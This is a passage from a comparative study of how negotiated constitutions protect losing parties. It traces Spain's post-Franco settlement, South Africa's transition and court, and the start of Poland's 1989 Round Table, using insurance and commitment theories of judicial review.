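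Parties that are unsure who will win should therefore tend to settle on a court, and a party that expects to be a permanent minority should ask for a veto, as South Africa's National Party did. Such a party will never govern alone, so a veto would barely restrict it but would restrict the majority after every election. As in the commitment explanation, the majority will agree only if it needs the minority's cooperation badly enough.

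Drafters can make a veto less obstructive by limiting it to certain subjects, such as language or schools, by letting it delay laws but not block them, or by adding a sunset clause. If they limit the subjects, someone has to decide whether a tax that closes village schools is a law about taxes or schools. Letting the minority decide allows it to stretch the veto to cover almost anything, but the veto may be worthless if the majority decides. Drafters usually give the decision to a court, so the minority still depends on judges.

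## Spain: a settlement between reformers and opposition, 1976 to the present

In November 1976 Franco's old parliament voted 425 to 59, with 13 abstentions, for Suárez's Law for Political Reform, which allowed an elected parliament to replace it. The law settled little else. It provided for a Congress of 350 deputies and a Senate, promised universal suffrage, and left the government to write the rules for the first election. In a referendum that December, 94 percent of voters approved the law.

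### Electoral rules written to win

The electoral system was the hardest point in that debate. Francoists close to Popular Alliance (AP), the new right-wing party of the former minister Manuel Fraga, wanted a majority system. The opposition parties, which were still illegal, made proportional representation a condition for taking part. The government kept the proportional principle but added what it called "corrective devices". Each of Spain's fifty provinces would be a separate district with a minimum number of deputies, regardless of population.

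*'Todavía no sé quiénes, pero ganaremos'* (Lago and Montero 2005) draws largely on ministers' memoirs to reconstruct what they wanted from these rules. The title, "I don't know who yet, but we'll win", is a remark that Pío Cabanillas, a former Franco minister, made in 1977 while Suárez's allies were still assembling their candidates. A year earlier the foreign minister, José María de Areilza, had complained that his colleagues were only calculating how to stop the right from ever losing power.

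The decree of March 1977 gave every province at least two seats and distributed the rest by population. It used the d'Hondt formula, which divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on and gives the seats to the highest results. If four parties win 40, 30, 18 and 12 percent in a province with three seats, the highest results are 40, 30 and 20 (half of 40). The largest party therefore gets two seats, the runner-up gets one, and the party with 18 percent gets none. In a district with thirty seats, the same 18 percent would win five. Alfonso Osorio, the deputy prime minister, later wrote that the government knew the formula would work like a majority system in districts with five seats or fewer.

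Polls gave 36 or 37 percent of the vote to the future Union of the Democratic Centre (UCD), the coalition that Suárez would lead. Óscar Alzaga, one of the experts who drafted the decree, said bluntly in 1989 that they had instructions to write a law that would turn this share into a majority of seats. He said they also tried to write it so that the Socialists would need 39 or 40 percent for a majority.

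The table shows the June 1977 election result as reported in Bonime-Blanc's *Constitution Making and Democratization*. The last column gives the seats each party would have won if seats had been exactly proportional to votes.

| Party | Share of votes | Seats won | Proportional share of 350 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCD | 34.7% | 165 | 121 |
| Socialists (PSOE) | 29.2% | 118 | 102 |
| Communists (PCE) | 9.2% | 20 | 32 |
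| AP | 8.4% | 16 | 29 |
| Basque Nationalist Party (PNV) | 2.0% | 8 | 7 |

UCD fell eleven seats short of a majority, with a vote share about two points below the polls Alzaga remembered. Alzaga was speaking twelve years later, and politicians tend to describe lucky results as planned. Miguel Herrero de Miñón, another of the drafters, attributes part of the design to the interior ministry's inability to draw a map of single-member districts. But he and Alzaga agree that the government gave rural provinces extra seats because it expected to do well there.

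These rules are hard to describe as insurance, because the government designed them to improve its own chances of winning. The opposition demanded protection but got little beyond the proportional principle. Herrero de Miñón recalled that none of the opposition's amendments to the decree succeeded.

### Amnesty and the Moncloa Pacts

Suárez had legalised the Communist Party in April 1977, and in return the communists accepted the monarchy and the flag. Suárez acted over the army's objections, and the navy minister resigned in protest.

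In October the new parliament passed an amnesty. The opposition had campaigned for one to free its prisoners, and the law covered politically motivated crimes, including killings committed before mid-December 1976. It also covered crimes that officials and police had committed against people exercising their rights. The law therefore gave personal insurance to both sides. However, it did not reinstate army officers who had belonged to a secret pro-democracy group, and they had to wait until 1986.

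The Moncloa Pacts followed later that month. Inflation was about 26 percent a year, and the left accepted a limit of roughly 22 percent on wage increases. The government promised tax reform, more social spending and wider civil liberties. AP signed the economic agreement but not the political one. The pacts gave the left a reason to keep workers off the streets while parliament wrote the constitution, and gave both sides some practice at keeping a deal.

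### Drafting the constitution

A panel of seven deputies wrote the first draft in secret. UCD had three places, and the Socialists, the Communists, AP and the Catalans had one each. UCD and AP together held 181 seats in Congress, five more than they needed for a majority, so they could have pushed through a right-wing constitution.

In early 1978 they came fairly close to trying. The Socialist on the panel, Gregorio Peces-Barba, walked out and accused UCD of breaking agreed compromises. By May UCD was bargaining with the Socialists again. Suárez's deputy, Fernando Abril Martorell, and the Socialists' second-in-command, Alfonso Guerra, settled many of the disputed articles over dinner at a Madrid restaurant. Congress approved the draft in July by 258 votes to 2, with 14 abstentions. In the December referendum 88 percent voted yes, on a turnout of 67 percent.

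The two large parties had little evidence for predicting how they would do in future elections. In the only free election in four decades, UCD had finished less than six points ahead of the Socialists, and it was a new coalition of small parties that might not hold together. Both parties could reasonably expect to spend time in government and in opposition.

Before the debate on the electoral article, the Socialists had sided with the communists in asking for a much more proportional Congress. But the 1977 result had shown that the existing rules gave the Socialists extra seats too, and they settled for entrenching those rules in the constitution. UCD had wanted to keep the electoral system out of the constitution, which would have let a later majority change it. It gave way, and Peces-Barba recalled that in exchange UCD got its own design for the Senate.

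### What the constitution protects

Nobody in the constituent parliament opposed having a constitutional court. The constitution gives it twelve judges with nine-year terms (Constitute Project, *Spain's Constitution of 1978*, 2017). Congress and the Senate each choose four by a three-fifths majority. The government names two, and the General Council of the Judiciary, which appoints and disciplines ordinary judges, names the other two.

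Three fifths of Congress is 210 seats. UCD and AP together could not reach that without the Socialists, and the Socialists could not reach it without UCD. The rules on who could challenge a law also suited the two large parties. A challenge requires fifty deputies or fifty senators, and in 1978 only UCD and the Socialists had fifty deputies, so the communists and AP would have needed allies. Regional governments and parliaments can also challenge laws, and individuals can complain that the state has violated their basic rights.

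The constitution has two amendment procedures. Most changes need three fifths of each chamber, followed by a referendum if a tenth of either chamber asks for one. If the chambers cannot agree, two thirds of Congress and a majority of all senators are enough. Changes to the founding principles, the most basic rights or the Crown need two thirds of each chamber, then a general election, another two-thirds vote in each new chamber, and a referendum. Spain has never used the second procedure.

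The constitution's electoral article entrenches both proportional representation and the provincial districts that make results less proportional. It also caps Congress at 400 seats, so parliament can do little to make the system more proportional without an amendment.

The drafters declared Spain's unity "indissoluble" and in the same article guaranteed autonomy to its "nationalities and regions". They did not list the regions or say exactly what each would control. Each region would negotiate a statute with parliament, and later changes would need the consent of both. When UCD tried to narrow these powers in the Senate, senators appointed by the king joined the Socialists and regional parties to stop it. The government can still compel a region to meet its legal obligations if an absolute majority of the Senate agrees.

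### Uncertainty, the army and foreign models

The insurance theory explains the court well. Two parties that might each govern next gave themselves a veto over its judges and a right to bring cases, while smaller parties got less. The theory does not explain as well why UCD chose not to write the constitution with AP alone. Commitment explains that choice better, because the left could have called strikes against a settlement imposed by the right and would have had strong reason to replace it after winning an election. Bonime-Blanc cites Spain's constitution of the 1930s as a text that satisfied only the dominant side.

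Fear of the army explains other parts of the settlement. Officers were not running for parliament, so the court and proportional representation did little for them. They worried about being prosecuted and about Spain breaking up. Jordi Solé Tura, the communist on the drafting panel, later wrote that the wording on national unity came in a note from the prime minister's office, already cleared with people he took to include the military. Without fear of the army, the drafters would probably still have wanted a court, but they might have written a different article on unity and a narrower amnesty.

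The drafters took from Germany the rule that Congress can remove a prime minister only by electing another one, and from Italy the idea of dividing the choice of constitutional judges among several bodies. They also let a parliamentary minority take a national law directly to the constitutional court. Italy gives minorities no such right, and it is the feature that a party worried about ending up in opposition would most want.

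### Who was left out

Bonime-Blanc says that AP and the Basques marginalized themselves by refusing to compromise. This is only partly fair to the Basques, because the PNV never had a seat on the drafting panel. The party called on its supporters to abstain in the referendum. Turnout in the Basque Country was about 45 percent, and fewer than a third of the region's voters endorsed the constitution. A generous statute in 1979 won the PNV over to the new system, but not the armed separatist group ETA, which killed more than 800 people, most of them after Franco's death. A seat for the PNV probably would not have stopped ETA, but the low vote made it easier for separatists to say that Spain had imposed the constitution.

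The amnesty harmed the dictatorship's victims. In 2008 the judge Baltasar Garzón opened an inquiry into the disappearance of more than 100,000 people during the civil war and under Franco. The Supreme Court tried Garzón for this and acquitted him in 2012, but ruled that the amnesty and the time limits on prosecution barred such inquiries.

The seven-member drafting panel also had no women, and the constitution still gives male heirs priority for the throne. Changing that rule would require the harder amendment procedure.

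### From a coup to a Socialist majority

On 23 February 1981 Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 Civil Guards seized Congress while it was voting on a new prime minister. A general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and ordered the army to obey the constitution. The coup collapsed the next day, for reasons that had little to do with the constitution's legal protections.

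The attempted coup of February 1981 failed, but it led UCD and the Socialists to agree to slow the transfer of power to the regions. They also passed a law to harmonize the powers of regional governments. The Basque and Catalan governments challenged it, and in 1983 the Constitutional Court struck down much of it. The court had protected regional parties against the two parties with the most influence over the appointment of its judges.

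By then the Socialists were in office, having won 202 of the 350 seats with 48 percent of the vote in October 1982. UCD's founders had written the electoral rules to give a winning party extra seats, and the same rules now worked against UCD. It fell to 11 seats with about 7 percent of the vote, when exact proportion would have given it 24.

The Socialists were eight seats short of three fifths, so they could not on their own amend the constitution or fill Congress's places on the Constitutional Court. They left those protections in place but changed others that needed only an absolute majority. In 1985 they abolished a procedure that let the opposition suspend important laws by challenging them before they took effect. They also had parliament choose all twenty ordinary members of the judicial council, where judges had previously elected twelve. The court upheld both changes.

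The same parliament kept the electoral system almost unchanged. Lago and Montero point out that the Socialists by then benefited most from its bias towards large parties, followed by AP. The system lasted partly because any party strong enough to replace it had usually just gained from it.

AP became the People's Party (PP), which took office in 1996. The Socialists returned to government in 2004, the PP in 2011, and the Socialists again in 2018. Each party had lost power and regained it, an experience that should make both value restraint.

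### The blocked appointments

The judicial council's term ended in December 2018. The governing Socialists needed the PP's votes to reach the three-fifths majority required to appoint new members, but the PP would not agree on them. The PP argued that judges should go back to choosing their own representatives. It also had less to lose from delay, because the old council, chosen when the PP had a majority, stayed in office until parliament replaced it.

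In 2021 the government's majority barred the expired council from making senior appointments, and vacancies built up on the Supreme Court. The dispute then spread to the Constitutional Court. In December 2022 its judges voted 6–5 to stop the Senate from voting on a government plan for filling the court's own vacancies. Two of the judges in the majority were serving past the end of their terms. The parties agreed on a new council in June 2024, with the European Commission mediating, and each chose ten members.

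If the old members stay on when talks fail, a three-fifths rule lets the party that prefers them block every replacement. The Spanish drafters had no remedy for this form of hold-up. They seem to have relied on each large party wanting agreement because it would need the other's consent later.

### Catalonia and the second amnesty

Catalan nationalists had a place on the panel that drafted the constitution, and about 90 percent of those who voted in Catalonia approved it. Their inclusion did not prevent a later conflict over what the bargain meant.

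In 2006 the Spanish parliament and Catalan voters approved a new statute that widened the region's powers. The PP challenged it, and in 2010 the Constitutional Court annulled parts of it and narrowed others. Support for independence rose sharply over the next few years. In October 2017 the Catalan government held an independence referendum that the court had suspended. The Spanish government took direct control of the region, and the Catalan president, Carles Puigdemont, fled to Belgium. The Supreme Court later jailed nine other leaders.

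After the 2023 election, the Socialist prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, needed the support of the seven deputies from Puigdemont's party, Junts, to stay in office. Junts demanded an amnesty in return (The Brussels Times, *Spain's Supreme Court clears Catalan separatist Carles Puigdemont*, 2026). Parliament passed the law in May 2024. Unlike the amnesty of 1977, it had the support of only one side of parliament, and the PP and the far-right party Vox opposed it throughout.

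The Supreme Court refused to apply the amnesty to the misuse of public funds, reasoning that the leaders had profited personally by spending public money on the referendum instead of their own. On 6 October 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected that reasoning by 7 votes to 5, according to Catalan News' *Spain's Constitutional Court backs amnesty for Catalan leaders* (2026). The Supreme Court lifted the warrant for Puigdemont's arrest that month and closed the case on 23 November. Qué!'s *Puigdemont confirma su regreso a Cataluña el 12 de diciembre* (2026) reports that he plans to return on 12 December.

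In the general election of 29 November, the PP won 133 seats in Congress and Vox 52, against 115 for the Socialists, according to the preliminary count in Xinhua's *Spain's right-wing parties secure majority of lower house seats* (2026). Sánchez conceded. A new majority could repeal the amnesty law, but repeal should not revive cases the courts have already closed, because the constitution forbids applying harsher criminal laws retroactively.

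### A few seats in the Senate

Control of the Constitutional Court was also at stake in the election. The terms of the four judges chosen by the Senate had expired in December 2025, and the PP, which controlled the chamber, had postponed replacing them until after the vote. Pascual (2026), in *Los planes del PP en el Constitucional para lograr la mayoría*, had reported in July that the party hoped to win three fifths of the Senate and name all four without the Socialists, which no party had done before. Progressive judges held a 7–5 majority and the four outgoing judges were evenly split, so four conservative replacements would have reversed the majority.

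The PP and Vox agreed not to run against each other for the Senate in nine provinces, as Qué!'s *El pacto PP Vox Senado para condicionar el Tribunal Constitucional* (2026) describes. They narrowly missed their target, by five seats according to López-Carrasco's *El PP mantiene la mayoría absoluta en el Senado* (2026) and by six according to El Plural's *Solo seis asientos en el Senado impiden a PP y Vox controlar* (2026).

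In Congress, which uses proportional representation, the two parties were 25 seats short of the same threshold. In the Senate, most provinces elect four members and each voter may choose up to three candidates, so the leading party usually takes three of the four seats. The PP won 128 of the 209 elected Senate seats, or 61 percent, while getting about a third of the vote for Congress. The Socialists, who had conceded the Senate's design to UCD in 1978, kept their veto over the judges there by a handful of seats.

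## South Africa: from a demanded veto to temporary power-sharing and a strong court

South Africa's negotiators had a much clearer idea of who would win than negotiators in Spain, where each of the two large parties could expect to govern before long. Black South Africans made up about three quarters of the population, most of them seemed certain to vote for the ANC, and the National Party, in power since 1948, had little prospect of governing alone again.

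In its constitutional plan of September 1991, the National Party asked for a permanent share of power. The leaders of the three to five largest parties would form a collective presidency, take turns as chair and decide by consensus. In a second chamber, each region's seats would be split equally among all parties with enough support there. Neither arrangement had an end date, so a fairly small party could have blocked the government indefinitely.

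Formal talks opened in December 1991 at the Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA). By May 1992 they had stalled over the majority an elected assembly would need to adopt a constitution. The government wanted 75 percent. The ANC preferred two thirds but offered 70 percent, and 75 percent for the bill of rights, if a referendum could break a deadlock. The government refused. According to South African History Online, the ANC formally withdrew its offer later that month and decided on a campaign of mass action.

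The next few months showed how much damage each side could do. In June residents of a workers' hostel killed about 45 people in the township of Boipatong. The ANC accused the police of complicity and broke off the talks. Millions of workers went on strike in August. In September soldiers of the Ciskei "homeland", one of the territories the government had set aside for black people, shot dead 28 ANC marchers at Bisho. Later that month Mandela and de Klerk agreed to resume negotiations, and the government accepted that an elected body would write the final constitution.

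### Slovo's sunset clauses

Writing from the ANC's side, Joe Slovo (1992) proposed in *Negotiations* a clause that would make power-sharing compulsory for a fixed number of years and then lapse. Slovo was a former leader of the South African Communist Party, the ANC's ally, and had helped to run the ANC's armed wing. He also suggested protecting the jobs or pensions of civil servants, soldiers and police, and granting some amnesties.

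Slovo told The Independent that neither side had won the long struggle, so neither could expect the other to surrender at the negotiating table. He judged a concession by whether it would permanently block further progress, which ruled out a lasting veto but allowed a coalition of a few years. We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause* adds that the ANC had no civil service of its own ready to take over, so Slovo thought it safer to work with the old, mostly Afrikaner officials than to give them a reason for sabotage.

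He also expected the balance of power to change completely after an election. The National Party would therefore have its guaranteed places while it could still do the most harm, and would lose them once the new government controlled the army and the ministries. He expected to be on the winning side, and his reasoning was that of the commitment theory.

Many of Slovo's comrades were appalled. Some in the Communist Party wanted to bring the government down with mass protests like those in Leipzig in 1989, according to Politicsweb's *The SACP since 1990*. Pallo Jordan, a member of the ANC's executive, argued that the proposals served the government's aim of compulsory coalitions. Green Left's *Winning democracy in South Africa* quotes him as writing that if the old security forces were kept, the ANC would be "building its own funeral pyre". The executive nevertheless accepted most of Slovo's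 approach in November 1992, and by February 1993 the ANC and the government had agreed in outline on a five-year government of national unity.

The National Party kept asking for a rule requiring a two-thirds majority for important cabinet decisions. It dropped the demand only in the last hours of the talks, in November 1993.

| | National Party's early demands | Interim constitution, 1993 | Final constitution, 1996 |
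|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition government | Permanent | Compulsory until 1999 | Voluntary after 1999 |
| Minority veto in the executive | Yes, through consensus | No, though ministers should seek consensus | No |
| Special majorities | 75% to adopt the final constitution | Two thirds to adopt it, or 60% after a deadlock | Two thirds, plus six of the nine provinces, to amend the bill of rights |

### Two constitutions and 34 principles

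The sides also disagreed about who had the right to write a constitution. The ANC and its allies said that only elected representatives did, while the government would not give up power without helping to design what came next. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Certification of the Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996) describes the compromise as a two-stage transition. The negotiators wrote an interim constitution, under which South Africans would elect a parliament. That parliament would also sit as a Constitutional Assembly and write the final text within two years.

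The final text had to comply with 34 Constitutional Principles that the negotiators had agreed in advance. These required, among other things, enforceable rights, independent courts, special majorities for constitutional amendments and, in general, proportional representation. They also protected the powers of the provinces and kept the government of national unity in place until 30 April 1999. The text could not take effect until a new Constitutional Court certified that all of it complied with the principles.

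Under the interim constitution, any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim cabinet posts in proportion to its seats. A party with at least 80 seats could name a deputy president. If fewer than two parties reached 80, the two largest would name one each, so the second-largest party was guaranteed a deputy presidency.

Three parties qualified for the cabinet in 1994. The ANC had 252 seats, the National Party had 82, and the Inkatha Freedom Party, a mainly Zulu party that had joined the election only a week before the vote, had 43. The formula divided their combined 377 seats by 28, one more than the number of ministers, which gave one ministry for every 13.46 seats. The ANC got 18 ministries, the National Party six and Inkatha three. De Klerk became one of two deputy presidents, but he and his ministers could not block decisions that the ANC's 18 ministers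 supported.

The electoral system was about as proportional as any in the world. Parties didn't need a minimum share of the vote to enter parliament, and roughly a quarter of one percent was enough for one seat. The African Christian Democratic Party won two seats with 0.45 percent. Single-member districts would probably have given the ANC a much larger majority, because its supporters outnumbered other voters in most of the country.

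Owners of land and businesses received a property clause. As enacted in 1993, it allowed the state to expropriate property only for public purposes and only with compensation. If the owner and the state could not agree on the amount, a court would set a "just and equitable" sum. The court had to consider the property's use, the history of its acquisition, its market value, the owner's investment in it and the interests of those affected. Another clause entitled people who had lost land under racially discriminatory laws to claim it back.

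Officials and soldiers of the old regime feared prosecution, and the interim constitution promised amnesty for politically motivated crimes. Parliament later required each applicant to disclose the crime in full to a Truth and Reconciliation Commission, a stricter condition than Spain's amnesty had imposed.

### The court refuses, then agrees

In May 1996 about 86 percent of the Constitutional Assembly, including the National Party, voted for the final text. Five political parties and 84 private parties then lodged objections with the Constitutional Court, which heard nine days of argument. On 6 September the court refused to certify the text.

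The judges approved most of the text but found several faults. The bill of rights was too easy to amend, two ordinary statutes were shielded from constitutional challenge, and the provinces had substantially less power than before. Watchdogs such as the auditor-general were not protected enough. The objection about provincial powers mattered to the losers of 1994 because the National Party governed the Western Cape and Inkatha governed KwaZulu-Natal.

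The Assembly passed an amended text on 11 October, and the Constitutional Court of South Africa certified it on 4 December (*Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution*, 1996). It entered into force in February 1997.

Certification was final, so nobody could later challenge the constitution for breaching the Principles. The Principles bound the people who wrote the 1996 text but not later parliaments with enough votes to amend it. Their protection was therefore also temporary, and after certification the losers depended on the amendment rules and the court.

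### How uncertain was the result?

The ANC won 62.65 percent of the vote in 1994, about four points short of two thirds. It had 312 of the 490 members of the Constitutional Assembly, which included the senators, and needed 327 to adopt a constitution. The small liberal Democratic Party and the Pan Africanist Congress, an African nationalist party, together had exactly the 15 more members it needed, although the two parties agreed on very little. The National Party had 99 members, far fewer than the 164 it needed to block a text by itself.

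The two-thirds requirement was also a weaker check than it looks. If a text had won only a simple majority in the Assembly, the government could eventually have put it to a referendum, where it needed 60 percent, less than the ANC had just won. If the referendum had failed, a newly elected Assembly could have adopted a constitution with 60 percent of its members. The Principles were harder to get around because they applied however the text was adopted and however large the ANC's majority was.

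The result therefore suggests that the ANC was very likely to govern but might not be able to write the constitution alone. The second point needs some care because the count was chaotic and the parties settled some disputes in KwaZulu-Natal by negotiation, so the exact percentages are not a reliable record of how people voted. But opinion polls before the vote also showed the ANC far ahead, and Mandela later wrote that he was relieved his party had missed two thirds, because otherwise people would have called the constitution the ANC's.

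This is a problem for the simplest version of the insurance theory. Suppose the ANC had a 95 percent chance of governing, and use the invented payoffs from earlier, in which a court lowers the governing party's payoff by 10 and raises the opposition's by 30, while a veto lowers the governing party's by 40 and raises the opposition's by 45. The court would then lower the ANC's expected payoff by 8, and the veto would lower it by about 36. An ANC thinking only of its electoral risks would have refused both.

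If the ANC stood to lose 20 from a breakdown in the talks, however, it should have accepted the court and still refused the veto, which is close to what happened. The National Party, with only a 5 percent chance of governing, would have valued the veto at about 41 and the court at 28, so it had good reason to ask for the veto first and settle for the court later. The commitment theory explains this outcome better than the insurance theory does, because the ANC knew it would probably govern but needed the cooperation of people who still controlled the army and most of the civil service.

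The change in the National Party's demands supports the same conclusion. The party needed at least as much protection in 1993 as in 1991, but it could get much less. It had turned down a 70 percent threshold for adopting the constitution and ended up with two thirds.

Hirschl argues that a declining elite hands power to judges who share its values. This fits the National Party's change of mind about a bill of rights. The party had rejected one for decades, began to study the idea in the mid-1980s, when white rule was already under severe pressure, and wanted one by the time of the talks. The explanation fits the new court less well, because the old elite did not control the appointments. President Mandela chose the Constitutional Court's first president, Arthur Chaskalson, who had helped to defend him at his trial in the 1960s. A judicial commission and the new cabinet had a large say in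 the other appointments. The court would take white property owners' rights seriously, but they had little reason to regard it as theirs.

The ANC's own beliefs also mattered. It had promised a bill of rights in its constitutional guidelines of 1988, before anyone had offered it a deal. Many of its members had been detained without trial and saw the value of independent judges, whatever they expected from the next election. This probably made the concession easier for the ANC, but it does not explain the compulsory coalition, which the ANC accepted reluctantly and let lapse.

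### The coalition that ended early

The National Party gave up its guaranteed places almost three years before they were due to expire. On 9 May 1996, the day after the Assembly adopted the final text, de Klerk announced that his party would leave the government. He objected that the constitution contained no power-sharing beyond 1999, and he wanted to lead a proper opposition. His ministers shared the blame for government policy but could not block it.

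Going into opposition did not stop the National Party's decline. Its share of the vote fell from 20 percent in 1994 to 7 percent in 1999, when it ran as the New National Party. It dissolved itself in 2005, by which time its leader was already in an ANC cabinet. Inkatha, which had less to gain from attacking the government, kept ministers in it until 2004.

Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017), in *Safeguarding Democracy*, distinguish three kinds of power-sharing: inclusive, which guarantees places in central government; dispersive, which gives powers to regions; and constraining, which limits what any government may do. In their data on the world's democracies since 1975, inclusive arrangements helped democracy survive only after recent civil conflict, while constraining ones helped with or without it. South Africa's settlement roughly followed this pattern, with a coalition for the dangerous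 first years and permanent limits afterwards. But one country cannot confirm the finding, and the coalition's early collapse did no obvious harm, perhaps because the worst danger had already passed.

### Presidents who lost in court

The court ruled against Mandela in September 1995. Parliament had let him amend a law on local elections by proclamation, and he had used this power in a dispute with the Western Cape, which the National Party governed. The judges held that parliament could not hand over its law-making power in this way. Mandela publicly accepted the decision. The case is a clear example of the protection that the insurance theory describes, because the party that had lost the national election used the court to stop the winner.

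Later presidents also lost cases before the court. In 2002 it ordered Thabo Mbeki's government to make an anti-HIV drug available to pregnant women in public hospitals. In 2016 it ruled that Jacob Zuma had failed to uphold the constitution by ignoring an order to repay public money spent on his private home, and he then repaid it. In 2021, after Zuma had left office, the court sentenced him to 15 months in prison for refusing to testify to a corruption inquiry. He surrendered to the police, and more than 300 people died in the riots that followed.

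In 2022 a parliamentary panel found that President Cyril Ramaphosa, the ANC's chief negotiator in the 1990s, might have violated the constitution over the theft of $580,000 in cash from a sofa on his farm. Parliament, where the ANC had a majority, declined to act on the report. The Constitutional Court later revived it, and by June 2026 Ramaphosa was asking judges to halt an impeachment inquiry (Njilo, 2026, *Ramaphosa says he’ll ‘suffer irreparable harm’ if impeachment process continues*). On 25 November the High Court in Cape Town ruled that the panel's report was unlawful, which ended the inquiry unless an appeal succeeds, according to *Ramaphosa Wins in Court* (allAfrica, 2026).

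The ANC's obedience to the court is harder to explain than Mandela's acceptance of a single defeat. The party won over 60 percent of the vote at every national election from 1994 to 2014. From 2004 to 2009 it held more than two thirds of the National Assembly and led all nine provincial governments, so it could have amended the bill of rights. In 2005 its government proposed giving ministers more control over the courts' administration, but it shelved the proposals after judges and lawyers protested.

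Stephenson's repeated game, in which each side obeys because it expects to need the court later, does not explain obedience by a party as strong as the ANC. Rivalry inside the party may have created some of the same incentive. Rulings against Zuma helped his opponents in the party, who forced him out in 2018, and a faction that could lose the next party conference has reason to want independent judges. The court also rarely threatened the ANC's hold on government. Obeying a ruling usually meant changing a policy or repaying some money, while defying one would have alarmed investors.

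### After the ANC lost its majority

In the 2024 national election the ANC's vote fell to 40 percent, giving it 159 of the 400 seats. Under plurality voting, a party that far ahead of its nearest rival might well have kept its majority. The ANC instead formed a coalition with the Democratic Alliance (DA), a liberal party with strong white support, and several smaller parties.

The parties called this a government of national unity, as in 1994, but no law compelled them to form it, so the ANC was free to choose partners it could work with. Under the old rules, Zuma's new party, uMkhonto weSizwe (MK), which won 58 seats, and the radical Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), which won 39, could both have claimed ministries. Inkatha, which joined the coalition, had only 17 seats and would not have been entitled to any.

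That coalition still governed in early December 2026, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *South Africa's Voters Shift to the Centre, but Coalitions Lag* (2026). The local elections of 4 November had strained it further. *Turnout Up, ANC Down, and a Wave of Coalitions* (Steyn, 2026) reports that the ANC's vote fell to about 31 percent, against 25 percent for the DA, and that the ANC went from controlling 122 municipal councils to 54 out of 213. The DA came first in Johannesburg, Tshwane and Ekurhuleni, but the ANC joined with the EFF and other parties to keep it out of power in all three.

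The ANC will choose Ramaphosa's successor in December 2027, and some contenders oppose working with the DA. Cilliers, in *South Africa's Local Elections*, also notes press reports that Ramaphosa was considering stepping down as party leader, which the ANC denied. The ANC can no longer assume that it will be the largest party after the national election due in 2029. It now has the ordinary insurance motive it lacked in 1993, and if the theory is right, it should become more protective of the courts as that election approaches. An ANC faction that expected to stay in power through an alliance with MK and the EFF might instead become less protective of them.

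### Land and the charge of protecting white wealth

Left-wing critics attacked the settlement while the parties were still negotiating it. One Trotskyist group argued during CODESA that every compromise would strengthen "the ruling bourgeoisie", according to the Marxists' Internet Archive's *Leninist-Trotskyist Tendency Index*. Many later critics similarly argue that the majority got the vote while the white minority kept most of the land and wealth. A government audit released in 2018 found that white people, less than a tenth of the population, owned 72 percent of the farmland held by individuals.

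Defenders of the constitution reply that it allowed much more redistribution than governments attempted. Market value is only one factor in setting compensation, and the final text adds that the property clause may not prevent land reform, subject to the usual limits on restricting rights. For years the government chose to buy land at prices that willing sellers accepted. In 2017 a panel led by former president Kgalema Motlanthe concluded that corruption, weak political will and small budgets had held back land reform more than the need to pay compensation. The Citizen's editorial *Court becomes last line of defence* (2026) similarly accuses the ANC of neglecting pressing issues, including land, until outsiders forced it to act.

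The reply is convincing about the slow pace of land reform, but it does not fully answer the criticism. Owners still got what they wanted from the pact, a strong assurance that the new majority would not simply confiscate their property. Dispossessed people bore much of the burden. Whether they would have done better without the pact depends on what would have followed a breakdown in 1993, and the violence of the previous year suggests it could have been far worse.

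The two-thirds rule protected the owners directly in December 2021, when the ANC tried to amend the property clause to allow expropriation without compensation. The amendment received 204 votes, 63 too few. The EFF voted against it because it wanted the state to take custody of all land. The government turned instead to an ordinary law, the Expropriation Act, which Ramaphosa signed in January 2025. It allows "nil compensation" in some circumstances, such as when an owner has abandoned the land.

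The DA challenged the Act in court while sitting in the government that has to carry it out. Three judges of the High Court in Cape Town heard five days of argument, starting on 3 August 2026 (Hawker 2026, *Unpacked*). AfriForum, which campaigns mainly for Afrikaners, argued that the property clause does not provide for expropriation without compensation (Nemakonde 2026, *Expropriation Act case*). The state replied that its opponents had misread the clause. Ramaphosa's lawyers also suggested that the judges could remove any problematic wording and keep the rest (eNCA 2026, *Ramaphosa's lawyers suggest word changes from Expropriation Act*).

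By early December 2026 there was no news of a judgment. If the High Court finds any part of the Act unconstitutional, its order will have no force until the Constitutional Court confirms it.

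## Eastern Europe: miscalculation in Poland, supermajorities in Hungary

South Africa's negotiators could predict the likely winner of their first free election. Poland's communists thought they could settle most of the result beforehand.

The Round Table talks ran from February to April 1989. Under the agreement, the communist party and its allies kept 299 of the 460 seats (65 percent) in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. Other candidates could compete for the remaining 161. Voters would freely elect a new Senate of 100 members. The two chambers together would choose a president, who would serve for six years, command the armed forces and have a veto over laws. Both sides expected General Jaruzelski to get the post. The free Senate was the communists' main concession in return for the strong presidency.

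They had some reason for confidence. Solidarity had only two months to organise a campaign. Most provinces would elect two senators regardless of population, which gave extra weight to the countryside, where the party expected to do well.

In June, Solidarity won all 161 open seats in the Sejm and 99 of the 100 in the Senate. The regime had also put 35 of its leading figures on an unopposed national list, where they needed only half the valid votes, and 33 of them failed to get it. Under proportional representation, even a fifth of the vote would have given the Communist party about 20 seats in the Senate.

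Jaruzelski won the presidency in July with one vote to spare, and only because some Solidarity members stayed away or spoiled their ballots. The reserved majority in the Sejm then broke up. The communist party held just 173 of the 299 seats, and the rest belonged to smaller parties that had obeyed it for forty years. In August two of these, with 103 seats between them, allied with Solidarity. The three together had 264 seats, and the Solidarity adviser Tadeusz Mazowiecki became prime minister. Jaruzelski left office in December 1990, halfway through his second year.

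The communists had bargained for guaranteed places in government and had shown little interest in limiting whoever governed. This fits the insurance theory if they believed they would stay in charge, and their choice of voting rules suggests that they did. The guarantees gave them little protection once their allies changed sides. The chance to compete again helped the party afterwards. Its successor, the Democratic Left Alliance, won the most seats in the 1993 election, and its leader, Aleksander Kwaśniewski, won the presidency in 1995.

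### A court left over from martial law

Poland's constitutional court, the Constitutional Tribunal, predated the Round Table. Lech Garlicki, who sat on it from 1993 to 2001, gives its history in Pasquino and Billi's collection and attributes its development to miscalculation, luck and the persistence of its judges.

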